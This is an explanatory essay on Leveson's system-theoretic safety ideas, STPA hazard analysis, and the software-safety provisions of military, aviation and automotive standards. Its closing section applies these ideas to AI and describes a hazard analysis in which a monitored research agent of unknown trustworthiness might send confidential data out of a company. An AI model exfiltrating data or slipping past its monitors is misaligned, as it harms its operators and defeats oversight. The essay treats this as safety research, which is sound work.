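Leveson calls safety an emergent property, which the *STPA Handbook* defines as a property that appears when the parts interact and is not in their sum. The safety of the invented level crossing is emergent because an engineer cannot tell whether the gate will be down in time by measuring the gate alone or the train alone. An aircraft's weight is not emergent, since an engineer can find it by adding up the weights of the parts.

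An analyst can derive a system's safety from its parts and their arrangement, although Leveson also describes emergent properties as "irreducible", which could suggest otherwise. For the crossing, calculating the speed limit took one line of arithmetic. Closed-loop proofs and Leveson's own method of analysis also depend on deriving safety in this way.

The word also separates safety from reliability less neatly than she suggests, because the reliability of a shell with two firing circuits also depends on how the circuits are connected. A single circuit does have a reliability of its own, whereas in her view a single part is neither safe nor unsafe. That difference is important, but "safety depends on interactions and context" expresses it just as well.

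In the systems theory that Leveson draws on, a higher level produces an emergent property such as safety by restricting what the parts below it may do. If every airline chose its own schedule, too many aircraft might arrive at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control can see all of them and keep them apart, which no single airline can do. For any hazard, then, an engineer should ask who can see all the parts involved and has the power to restrict them. Perhaps nobody had both that view and that power on the day Kletz's reactor overheated.

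### Applying STPA to the reactor

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* teaches it using Kletz's reactor. The current version of STPA has four steps.

The first step is to decide what the analysis should prevent. Thomas lists two losses: deaths from exposure to toxic chemicals, and economic loss. The hazards that could lead to them are the release of the toxic chemical and the plant being unable to make its product. A hazard has to be a state of the whole system, so "the oil gauge fails" would not belong on the list.

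In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Here the operator tells the computer to start or stop the process, the computer opens and closes the valves for the catalyst and the cooling water, and the valves act on the reactor. Signals about the state of the plant travel back up. The diagram needs no detail about wiring or sensors, so the team can draw it before anyone has chosen them. It can also show what is missing. For example, the team might ask which signal gives the computer information about how much heat the reaction is giving off.

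In the third step, the analyst asks when each command would be dangerous. In STPA, a command that leads to a hazard in some context is an unsafe control action, and there are four types of these actions. The first two rows below follow Thomas, and the third, for the command in the fault rule, is invented.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
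|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the catalyst valve | – | While the water valve is closed | More than X seconds before the water valve opens | – |
| Open the water valve | While the catalyst valve is open | – | More than X seconds after the catalyst valve opens | Valve stops opening too soon while the catalyst valve is open |
| Hold the water valve where it is | – | Just after the catalyst is added, before the cooling matches the heat of the reaction | – | Hold continues while the reaction gives off more and more heat |

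The accident appears in the third row, under "given". It would have appeared even without that row, because Thomas's table already includes the case in which the water valve stops opening too soon. An analyst who knows that the reactor needs much more cooling once the catalyst is in can fill in either cell without thinking of a gearbox.

The team then turns each unsafe action into a constraint, for which it needs a value for X. In the example with invented figures, the reactor warms by 0.18 K for every second that the water stays at its low flow. Opening the valve takes a minute and lets the temperature rise by about another 4.2 K. If the designers allow a rise of 10 K, the computer can wait (10 − 4.2) ÷ 0.18 = 32 seconds before it starts to open the valve. The constraint is then:

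*Once the catalyst has been added, the computer must start opening the water valve within 32 seconds and must not stop until the cooling at least matches the heat of the reaction, whatever faults it detects elsewhere in the plant.*

This rules out the accident, but Leveson's own requirement that water must be flowing whenever catalyst is added might not have ruled it out. However, the 32-second figure comes from the heat balance, which STPA does not supply, and is valid only if the heat release stays constant.

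The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could come about or how a safe command could fail to work. For the reactor, they might include these (all but the first are invented):

- The program tells the computer to hold every valve when anything goes wrong, and a false low-oil signal arrives just after the catalyst is added.
- The catalyst valve sticks open after a command to close. It has no position sensor, so the computer records it as closed and turns the water down.
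- Residue on a temperature sensor delays its readings, so the computer increases the cooling too late.
- The computer opens the water valve at the right time, but the supply pump has stopped.

The team still needs someone who knows the program. If the team asks what could make the computer hold the water valve, that person will answer "any fault", which reveals the bad rule. A HAZOP or a fault tree could also have uncovered the rule, but in STPA the team asks this question routinely because it has to go through every command.

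The *STPA Handbook* calls the four types "provably complete". They do cover every way a command can be unsafe, but this guarantees little, because a team can still forget a command or a situation. An empty cell in Thomas's table shows how easily this happens. The table has no entry for the computer never opening the catalyst valve, although the plant then cannot make its product, which is his second hazard. He may have meant the table to cover only the toxic release.

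### Comparisons with older methods

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports that people often think STPA covers all the causes that classical techniques find, and more. The evidence for this is mixed, and much of it comes from people who developed or taught STPA.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, one of the newer comparisons, compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, a method for working out what happens when each function of a system goes wrong. It concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made of several interacting, software-heavy parts. But it bases this mainly on the methods' procedures and the kinds of requirement they produce, which is weaker evidence than the number of real accidents each method predicted.

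In a 2019 comparison, one researcher analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences, and found 21 hazards. Another used STPA and found 22. Thirteen hazards appeared in both analyses, eight only in the FMEA and nine only in the STPA. The researchers estimated that the two analyses took about the same time. Because a different person did each analysis, some of the difference in results may be due to the people rather than the methods.

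Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, controlled for this better. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system, so that across the groups every method was applied to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training before each task, then two hours to write software safety requirements.

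| Average per method | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found ("recall") | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of types of requirement found ("coverage") | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest, but per minute it still produced about 10 per cent more than FMEA and 45 per cent more than fault trees. Its average time was close to the two-hour limit, so some students might have found more requirements with more time.

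These figures are less impressive than they look. Recall normally means the share of all real items that a method finds, but the three recall figures here add up to exactly 1. That would be an odd coincidence if the methods had found some of the same requirements and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had counted each shared requirement once. The figures probably show each method's share of all the requirements written, regardless of importance or duplication. The coverage score relied partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. Each average also comes from only three group reports, all by beginners.

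#### A blind test on a nuclear plant's pump

One test involved a real incident. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, was comparing hazard analysis methods for digital controls. Its team described the work at a 2013 meeting of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The incident happened in an emergency system that uses a steam turbine to pump cooling water into a reactor. During a test, the operators pressed the start button and the system shut itself down. They tried two or three times with the same result. A closed steam valve was leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute (rpm) before they started. To protect the turbine from leaks like this, the software cut off the steam if the turbine reached 1,000 rpm before a signal confirmed that the start was genuine. The signal always came first when the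 turbine started from a standstill, but this time the turbine was already turning and reached 1,000 rpm first, so the software shut down a pump that the reactor might have needed in an emergency. The control room display showed the flow of water but not the speed of the turbine, so the operators could not see what was happening.

Bruce Geddes, a member of the EPRI team, gave a diagram of the system to Thomas and another MIT researcher, Blandine Antoine, without telling them about the incident. Within about three days they sent back a list of ways the system could misbehave, which included the real cause of the incident. Geddes said that FMEA and fault trees would not have revealed that cause.

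This is better evidence than a count of requirements, because the analysts found something that had gone wrong. But it was one incident, and experts in STPA did the analysis. The transcript does not show how many other causes they listed, or whether equally skilled users of another method had the same chance to find this one. Dennis Bley, a committee member, said that other equipment in nuclear plants also has protective logic that must be overridden in an emergency. An experienced nuclear engineer might therefore have thought of the problem with any method, or with none.

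HAZOP did better on a second incident in the same project. A technician removing a failed communication module dropped a screw, which short-circuited the board that the modules plugged into and disabled another module. The plant lost two of its circulating-water pumps and shut down. A fault tree had shown that losing two modules was enough to cause this, and a HAZOP showed how one fault could disable both. The FMEA had missed that fault, although the people who did it had some 30 years of experience. The team already knew about the incident and was looking for a method that would find it, so the HAZOP was not a blind test. Geddes said that the team needed a trained facilitator from Rolls-Royce, who had to take them through the method at least twice.

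Thomas lists several more comparisons, nearly all favourable to STPA. In one, an existing FMEA of a blood gas analyser had found 75 causes of accidents, and a master's student using STPA found 175 with less effort. Nine of the student's scenarios had led to the most serious class of American product recall. The recalls are good evidence, but the totals are weaker evidence because one analyst may count as five causes what another counts as one. In several other cases, STPA "captured everything in fault tree, plus more". The STPA analysts had an advantage if they could read the earlier fault tree, but Thomas does not say in the list whether they could.

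*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests that a better way to judge such methods is to compare the causes analysts identified with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime. This would show what the analysts missed and how many of the causes they identified never led to a reported hazard.

### What STPA costs and leaves out

The amount of work depends on how many of the possible situations a team considers. In the EPRI version, analysts considered every command in every combination of conditions that its controller had to take into account. The pump's operators had to know whether plant conditions were normal, which of two control panels was in use, whether the system was in manual or automatic mode, and whether the flow was too low, too high or right. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, and with five ways for a command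 to go wrong, a single command needs 120 entries. The team analysed only one of the pump system's four commands. Geddes told the NRC meeting that applying every method fully to every example would have made the report 500 or 600 pages long.

Turner, Wheeler and colleagues reviewed the same methods at Sandia National Laboratories in *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security* and called examining each control action "tedious" for a complex system. They also found that STPA was not suited to working out how single parts fail. The dropped screw supports their recommendation to pair it with FMEA for this.

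A smaller analysis can still be worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight, but even one major incident could easily cost more than the engineers' time.

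#### No probabilities

STPA does not estimate likelihoods, and the *STPA Handbook* presents this as a deliberate choice. It tells analysts to assume the worst conditions and to list an unsafe action even if a backup would probably prevent harm. It also argues that software and people do not fail at random in the way that probabilities require. But an owner who receives a list of 175 causes has to decide which to fix first, and ranking them by severity doesn't help much if half of them could kill someone.

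The argument about software holds for unknown mistakes, since nobody can say how likely a program is to contain one. But once a team has found a mistake, it can often estimate how frequently the circumstances that trigger it will occur. In the invented reactor, about one fault signal in 600 would arrive during the 47 dangerous seconds. If 20 signals a year arrived during batches, the reactor would overheat about once in 30 years unless someone intervened. That estimate would be useful to an owner with several such plants.

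The American nuclear industry is trying to combine the two approaches. Sandia National Laboratories has applied HAZCADS, a method that identifies unsafe control actions with STPA and then uses a fault tree. Guidance from NEI, the industry's trade association, combines STPA with insights from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen. A fault tree can show which unsafe actions matter most to the plant, but it can't produce a believable failure rate for new software.

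#### Dependence on the analyst

Like fault tree analysis, STPA depends on the people who carry it out. The students in Stuttgart were able to apply it after two hours of training, but nobody checked their work against real accidents. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) acknowledges that newcomers may get stuck when writing scenarios, and he proposes a formal structure to guide them and help reviewers look for gaps. This structure should help with scenarios that follow from the diagram, but a reviewer working from the same diagram may not notice that something is missing from it.

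#### When to stop

Analysts can also keep asking why indefinitely. The oil signal was false because the gauge or its wiring was faulty, perhaps because of poor maintenance, which may have resulted from a small budget. Leveson criticised older accident models because the choice of where to stop was arbitrary, but her own method has the same difficulty. The *STPA Handbook*, for example, has "Etc." at the end of its list of reasons why an aircraft's brakes might not receive a touchdown signal.

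A team can often stop looking for deeper causes once it has a constraint that works regardless of them. If no fault signal can interrupt the cooling, the team does not need to list every way an oil gauge can go wrong. This works less well when the cause lies in something the constraint depends on. A program that keeps the cooling matched to the reaction needs a correct temperature reading, so the team would still have to ask why the sensor might be wrong.

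### Should safety come from design or from people adapting?

STPA depends on engineers foreseeing enough to write useful constraints. Resilience engineering, another school of safety research, focuses more on what people do when something unforeseen happens. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, contrasts "Safety-I", the aim of having as few things as possible go wrong, with "Safety-II", the aim of having as many as possible go right. He argues that work usually succeeds because people constantly adjust to conditions the procedures don't cover, so safety specialists should study everyday work as well as accidents, and protect people's ability to adjust.

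Leveson wrote *Safety III* in 2020 largely as a reply to Hollnagel. She argued that his Safety-I is a caricature of what safety engineers do, and that relying on operators to cope leaves them with problems that designers should have removed.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. In the 2004 paper, Leveson wrote that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, usually for good reasons, and that workers can bring a plant close to chaos by following every rule. She drew on David Woods, another founder of resilience engineering, who described how defences erode under pressure to produce more. They disagree about where to set the limits. Leveson accepts that people will adapt but wants the design to keep them within safe boundaries, while Hollnagel doubts that designers can know in advance where all those boundaries are.

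The *STPA Handbook* treats humans "in the same way as other types of system components", with commands, feedback and process models. This helps analysts find out what a pilot cannot see. But a table of unsafe actions leaves out the times when a person rescues a situation that the designers never considered, as the crew did on the flight before the Lion Air accident.

That crew's improvisation saved the aircraft, but the pilots in Moscow also improvised and made the crash worse because they did not realise the thrust reversers were still stowed. The operators of the emergency pump had a similar problem. Pressing the button again was reasonable, but they could not see why it failed and had no way to override the software.

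People can therefore adapt only with the information and controls that designers have given them. Leveson points out that designers who fail to anticipate a situation may also fail to anticipate what operators will need to know in it. This is a reason to provide equipment that is useful in many kinds of emergency. In Kletz's reactor, a water valve that could be opened by hand and a plain temperature gauge with its own alarm might have been enough.

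## Standards and shared responsibility between the two professions

A HAZOP or an STPA helps only if the people who know the plant and the people who know the program are both required to take part, and someone is required to act on what they find. Large projects set these duties out in contracts and standards.

### American military rules

When Leveson wrote her 1986 survey, the US military's safety standard was MIL-STD-882B, issued in March 1984. It required contractors to find a system's hazards and then eliminate them or reduce the risk "to a level acceptable to the managing activity" (quoted in *Systems safety including DOD standards*). A July 1987 notice added software tasks, so a contract could now require safety tests and hazard analyses of the software's requirements, design, code and later changes.

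The next edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), dropped the separate software tasks and made software part of the analysis of the whole system. This fits Leveson's view that software is dangerous only within a system, but it probably made software easier to overlook. A year later, Leveson recounts, Defense Secretary William Perry abolished military standards in favour of commercial ones. No comparable commercial standard for system safety existed, so the military eventually brought its own back in a weaker form. The current edition, 882E, again has a mandatory section on how software contributes to risk, according to the NDIA conference briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (2012).

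In her 1987 teaching guide, Leveson proposed that each project have a software safety group. Its members would analyse the software's hazards, attend every design review, sit on the board that approves changes, and record what happened to each hazard. They would also work with the system safety group. Such a group could have told the HAZOP team for Kletz's reactor about the fault rule.

### The Nuclear Safety Cross Check Analysis

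The Air Force had a stricter procedure for nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Safety Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA), which Leveson described in the 1986 survey. Analysts independent of the developers first turned the Defense Department's general rules on nuclear safety into specific requirements for one weapon's software. They then rated each software function by how far it could influence a critical event such as arming or launch, and the project manager used the ratings to decide where to focus the effort. A written plan set the analyses, tests and criteria before the work started, so nobody could relax them later to meet a deadline.

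The procedure is still in use. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), last changed in 2022, states that "a systems view is essential". The office that runs the weapon programme must trace every critical signal from the human decision to the function it activates, and list what each component along the way could do to it. A component that only converts an encrypted signal from one format to another cannot read or meaningfully alter the signal, so it has no safety impact on it. Software that can initiate, alter or validate a critical signal needs an NSCCA, however simple the code.

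The NSCCA team must come from a different company or government organisation and have separate management and funding. For at least three years, the developers may not hire a former team member to work on the same programme. The team writes its own test procedures, recompiles the program, and compares the result bit for bit with the developers' version. It must also consider sabotage. Most importantly for Leveson's argument, the team must show that the software, besides meeting its requirements, cannot contribute to a nuclear safety violation in any way.

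To remain independent, the team may not share its methods, plans or other verification data with the developers, who learn of a problem through a discrepancy report. This rule stops developers from writing a program to pass known tests, but it also keeps them from seeing an expert analysis of how their program could do harm. They therefore depend on the programme office to pass on what they need to know about the weapon.

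### Unwanted braking on an airliner

Civil aviation and the car industry divide the work differently. Unintended hard braking is a hazard in both and illustrates the difference (the designs and figures used here are invented). If the brakes come on when an airliner taking off is already too fast to stop on the runway, it may also be unable to fly.

SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including checks that the requirements are right. It refers readers to SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) for safety assessment, and to DO-178C, published by the standards body RTCA in 2011, for software. Regulators accept all three guidelines as a way of meeting the law, but their recognition can lag behind new editions.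 For example, the FAA's circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which the agency lists as active, still cites the previous edition of ARP4754.

The hazard passes through these steps:

1. Safety engineers list what can go wrong with each function of the aircraft. They class unwanted braking late in the take-off run as catastrophic, which means that it must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.
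2. They test a proposed design against the hazard before anyone builds it. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Introduction for Engineers and Managers* explains that this step can change the design and produces new safety requirements. Here the engineers might decide that two separate computers must agree before the brakes come on.
3. The software team receives the requirements for its program and a level from A to E. The level sets the amount of care, in place of a failure rate. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.
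4. The software team writes more detailed requirements, then the code, and shows that each piece traces back to what it received. At level A, someone other than the author has to do many of the checks. The FAA, or company engineers acting on its behalf, review the evidence.
5. The software team sends back any requirement it had to add for itself, which DO-178C calls a derived requirement, along with its test evidence and known problems.
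6. Safety engineers check the finished system against the requirements from the first two steps.

The fifth step joins the two professions. Suppose a programmer decides that the brake computer will open the brake valve for half a second whenever it starts up, to check that the valve moves. This test is not in the system requirements. It is harmless at the gate, but if the power flickers during take-off, the computer restarts and the brakes come on. A safety engineer who sees the new requirement can add that the test must not run while the wheels are turning.

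But the programmer has to recognise that the requirement is new. If the system requirements include "monitor the brake valve", the programmer may reasonably treat the start-up test as part of that requirement. Every line of code then traces to an approved requirement, and the safety engineers never hear about the test.

### Unwanted braking in a car

Many cars brake by themselves when their sensors detect an obstacle. If a car does this on an empty stretch of motorway, the driver behind may run into it. Whether ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 applies depends on why the car braked:

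| Why the car braked | Standard |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changed a distance of 80 metres to 8 | ISO 26262 |
| A coding mistake had the same effect | ISO 26262 |
| The radar worked normally, but the software took a steel bridge for a stopped lorry | ISO 21448 |
| Someone sent false signals to the radar | Neither (a separate standard covers cybersecurity) |

Under ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means people can hardly control the situation). The standard sets the level with a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hard braking on a motorway could kill someone (3), cars spend much of their time on such roads (4), and the driver behind may have no time to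 react (3), so the hazard is rated D. If the engineers believed that most drivers would manage to stop, they would rate controllability 2 and the level would drop to C. How much care goes into the software therefore depends partly on a guess about how other drivers will react, much as Boeing's hazard rating for the 737 MAX depended on a guess about how pilots would react.

The engineers use the hazard to derive a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard unless a collision is imminent". They divide this goal into requirements for the system, and then for the hardware and the software. The programmers receive the software requirements, the level assigned to each, and a description of how the program and the electronics exchange data. At level D, the people who review the most important documents must be independent of the department that produced them. The programmers report what their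 own safety analysis finds, and engineers finally test whether a complete car meets the safety goals.

The steel bridge needs a different approach, because the car did what its designers specified. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard, including those from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger the wrong behaviour and then change the design. For example, they might make the car brake only when a camera also detects the obstacle. The programmers then receive a new specification. The change may solve the problem with bridges but make the car miss a real lorry at night, so the engineers have to consider both mistakes together.

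They must also look for triggers that nobody has thought of, mostly by driving. If a car covers *n* kilometres without any unwanted braking, its true rate of unwanted braking is below 3/*n* per kilometre with about 95 per cent confidence. To show that unwanted braking happens less than once in 10 million kilometres, the test cars would have to drive 30 million kilometres without it happening. If the programmers then change how the car recognises obstacles, much of that evidence no longer applies.

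ISO 21448 formally requires engineers to look for the problem Leveson described, in which a system works as specified but is still dangerous. However, mud on the radar might count as a sensor fault under ISO 26262 or, under ISO 21448, as a normal condition that the design should handle. If a company has a separate team for each standard, each team could assume that the other is dealing with the mud.

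### When the requirement is wrong

Suppose an airliner's automatic brakes are meant to work after landing, and a systems engineer writes that they must come on when the wheels are turning faster than 60 knots. The wheels also turn that fast during take-off, so the software team could meet every objective in DO-178C and still deliver a program that brakes during take-off. Moving the software from level C to the stricter level A would make it more certain that the program follows the requirement, even though the requirement is wrong.

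Leveson gives a real example of certified parts that did not work together. The FAA issued a directive about an aircraft whose stall warning could come late if the aircraft approached a stall while its flaps were moving, even though each component worked as specified. She also repeats C. O. Miller's story about a documentary on the Paris DC-10 crash, which followed the failure of a baggage door. The head of the FAA replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it," when the interviewer asked how he could still consider the door safe after an earlier accident had shown its weakness.

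Defenders of the standards would say that the wrong braking rule is a failure under ARP4754B, which makes systems engineers responsible for checking requirements. DO-178C leaves out that task on purpose. A programmer is badly placed to judge how an aircraft should behave on a runway, and if everybody were responsible for the rule, perhaps nobody would check it. The aviation committees also treat software as part of their concern. One committee member, Noorman, told Aerospace America that ARP4754 had always been about what had to happen at the hardware and software level, and that the 2010 edition explained more explicitly how the processes connect.

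This is reasonable in principle, and Leveson's method also includes a handover from safety engineers to programmers. Her method additionally has someone trace hazards found in software tests back to the whole system.

 

It is harder to establish how well the handover works in practice. According to the tool supplier LDRA, projects under MIL-STD-882E assign each piece of software one of five control categories and one of four severity categories, and the combination determines the minimum safety tasks. Smith reported in a conference presentation that projects typically copied the table of tasks into their safety plans without specifying what evidence each task should produce. JS-SSA, a joint services group, later issued a guide to these tasks, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). According to DeLuca, a working group had identified 62 gaps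 in the standard by 2024, though these concern the whole standard and not only software.

In aviation, the strongest evidence that the system works is that flying on airliners is very safe. But airliner designs have mostly changed slowly, and Leveson writes that accident rates rose on aircraft with new technology such as electronic flight controls. Regulators and engineers have recently strengthened system-level safety assessment. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the rules for these assessments more comprehensive and consistent, partly in response to accidents and incidents in service. ARP4754B puts more emphasis on finding unintended behaviour, according to DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*. Comparing the wrong requirements that reviewers caught with those they missed would test the handover better, but the count would leave out any errors that nobody has noticed.

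### Components developed before their system

The handover is even harder when a supplier designs a component before knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The two companies then divide assume-guarantee reasoning between them. The supplier assumes what the component's safety requirements and surroundings will be, develops the component to suit them, and writes the assumptions down. The carmaker must then check that each assumption holds in its car. If one does not, either the component or the car has to change.

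Suppose a supplier sells a brake controller on the assumption that a car can tolerate 0.2 seconds of unwanted braking. The controller detects a fault within 0.1 seconds and orders the brakes to release, which the supplier assumes will happen within another 0.1 seconds. A carmaker fits the controller to a van whose brakes take 0.25 seconds to release. The unwanted braking can now last 0.35 seconds. If the van slows at 8 m/s² throughout, it loses about 10 km/h instead of 6. Neither the controller nor the brakes are faulty, and the controller would still pass the supplier's tests.

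The carmaker can find this out from the written assumption if someone who knows the brakes reads it. A list of 300 assumptions that goes only to the software department may not help. The supplier must also know what to write down. The Ariane 5 reference unit came from a rocket that stayed within the horizontal velocity limit so easily that the limit hardly looked like an assumption.

The Department of the Air Force avoids some of this guesswork by restricting reuse. It accepts software certified by the National Security Agency without recertifying it only if the software runs in an environment identical to the original, including the processor design, clock rate, operating system and compiler. This rule would be impractical for a supplier to 20 carmakers. The manual's rules are looser for software for some supporting facilities, where a product can qualify for an exemption after five years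 on the market if the project uses it as its makers intended and explains the exemption.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and ISO 26262 requires one for cars. The US military's *Joint SW Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* has a section on writing them for off-the-shelf software.

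Part of a safety case for the van might look like this:

- **Claim:** on public roads, unwanted hard braking is rare enough to be acceptable.
  - **Faults:** no single fault causes more than 0.2 seconds of braking. The evidence is a series of tests in which engineers deliberately caused faults.
    - **Assumption:** the brakes release within 0.1 seconds of the order.
  - **Normal operation:** the van rarely mistakes harmless objects for obstacles. The evidence is 30 million kilometres of driving.
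  - **Link:** every cause of unwanted braking belongs to one of these two groups.

A set of test reports would leave out a statement like the last line. Once it is written down, a reviewer can ask which group covers mud on the radar, or what happens if two faults occur together. The assumption about the brakes is also easy to see, and a mechanic with a stopwatch could show that it is false. People who write a safety case this way have to explain how they get from a correct program to a safe van.

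A safety case could also contain the claim "the software complies with ISO 26262 at level D, so the van is safe", with 4,000 pages of evidence attached. The inference from compliance to safety would be as weak as before, but the number of pages would make it look stronger. A reviewer with two weeks to read them will probably check only that the documents exist.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the company had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The people involved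 had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

Leveson made a similar objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". A new name will not do much by itself, but an independent team assigned to break the argument, like the one in an NSCCA, probably would. On the van, that team could break the argument by finding a single brake that takes a quarter of a second to release.

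## The argument applied to AI models

A company that releases a large language model is in much the same position as the supplier that developed a brake controller before knowing which vehicle it would go into. A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text, and people use it to answer questions, write programs and operate other software. The supplier knew that its part would control a brake, whereas the same language model may draft a birthday greeting for one customer and edit a hospital's database for another, usually without its developer knowing about either use. Several researchers have concluded that Leveson's argument applies to these models, while others have replied that models are too unlike brake controllers for the argument to establish much about them.

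### Prompts, answers and what happens next

A common safety test gives a model a list of prompts and scores its answers. The list may be a fixed benchmark, or people may write new prompts to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming. Either way, the tester compares inputs with outputs, so this is an open-loop check. The parts correspond closely to those of the invented level crossing:

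| | Level crossing | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Signal from the sensor | Prompt, documents, results from other programs |
| Output | Order to lower the gate | Text, or a command to another program |
| Controlled process | Gate, trains and drivers | Readers, files, accounts and machines that the output affects |
| A domain assumption | No train averages more than 37.5 m/s | A pharmacist checks the dose before anyone takes it |

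Tests of agents reproduce part of the feedback between a model and its surroundings. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In a simulated office, each command the agent gives changes the files it reads next, much as a driving program's steering changes its next view of the road. But the simulation leaves out most of the people who would rely on the agent's work.

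The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) why a prompt and its answer may not be enough to judge whether a use of a model is safe. Phishing emails, for example, trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A criminal and an honest manager may both ask a model for an email about an urgent deadline with a link to click, and both may get the same text. The danger is in the page that the link opens, which the model never receives. As with the two trains at the crossing, the input and output are identical and only the outcome differs, so no test of the model can distinguish the two cases.

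The model could refuse all such requests. But if one request in 10,000 came from a criminal (an invented figure), it would turn away 9,999 honest people for each criminal it stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put defences where the missing information is available. An email scanner can check the link, and a company that hosts a model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still help with a campaign of misleading posts.

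The essay allows a few exceptions. Checking the output is enough for sexual images of children, because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It was also nearly enough for the crossing whose gate stayed down permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew this exception because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for models to refuse all requests for nude images, since this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing all requests for emails.

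Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they expect it to apply less to accidents. Agents have weakened it somewhat since 2024, because an agent that both writes the email and builds the web page has access to both parts of the fraud and can refuse. A careful criminal can still divide the work between two models, or build the page without one.

### Good parts in harmful systems

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to accidents and everyday harm. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two groups.) They hold that benchmark scores, robustness and alignment are properties of a component, and that these properties are necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. Robustness means that small disturbances to the input do not upset the output, and alignment means that the model behaves as its developers intended.

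One example is a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had worried about bias. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has had $10,000 of treatment and the other $7,000 (invented figures). Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would rank the first patient higher, so more accurate predictions would not fix the problem.

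This is a wrong requirement, like the 30-second wait on a line with fast trains. It could also count as a fault in the model, because retraining the model to predict illness would help. The example shows that a model can score well even when its target is a harmful choice, but it gives no reason to look for the remedy outside the model.

Kroll and colleagues argue that a large general-purpose model still has many parts that can interact, because it combines a great many components, inputs and human decisions. They also warn against relying on a person to catch the model's mistakes. If a chatbot recommends medicines that should not be taken together and a nurse misses the error, people will blame the nurse, who may not have had the time or information to notice it.

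Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, made a similar case earlier. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he defines an AI system as the technology together with the people and institutions around it, and argues that safety can exist only in this whole system. He also applies seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he responds to the International AI Safety Report, a large review of evidence on AI risks. He welcomes the report's mention of system safety but considers its main idea of safety too narrowly technical.

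These papers rely heavily on Leveson and on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The disasters show that a system made of sound parts can be dangerous, but not how often AI causes harm this way.

### Two hazard analyses of AI systems

Simon Mylius tried a more practical approach in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He analysed an imaginary AI company in which an agent of unknown trustworthiness helps with research and has access to confidential code. Other models and human auditors monitor its work. He took the scenario from a published safety case sketch, listed 18 hazards, and traced one of them, the agent sending confidential data out of the company.

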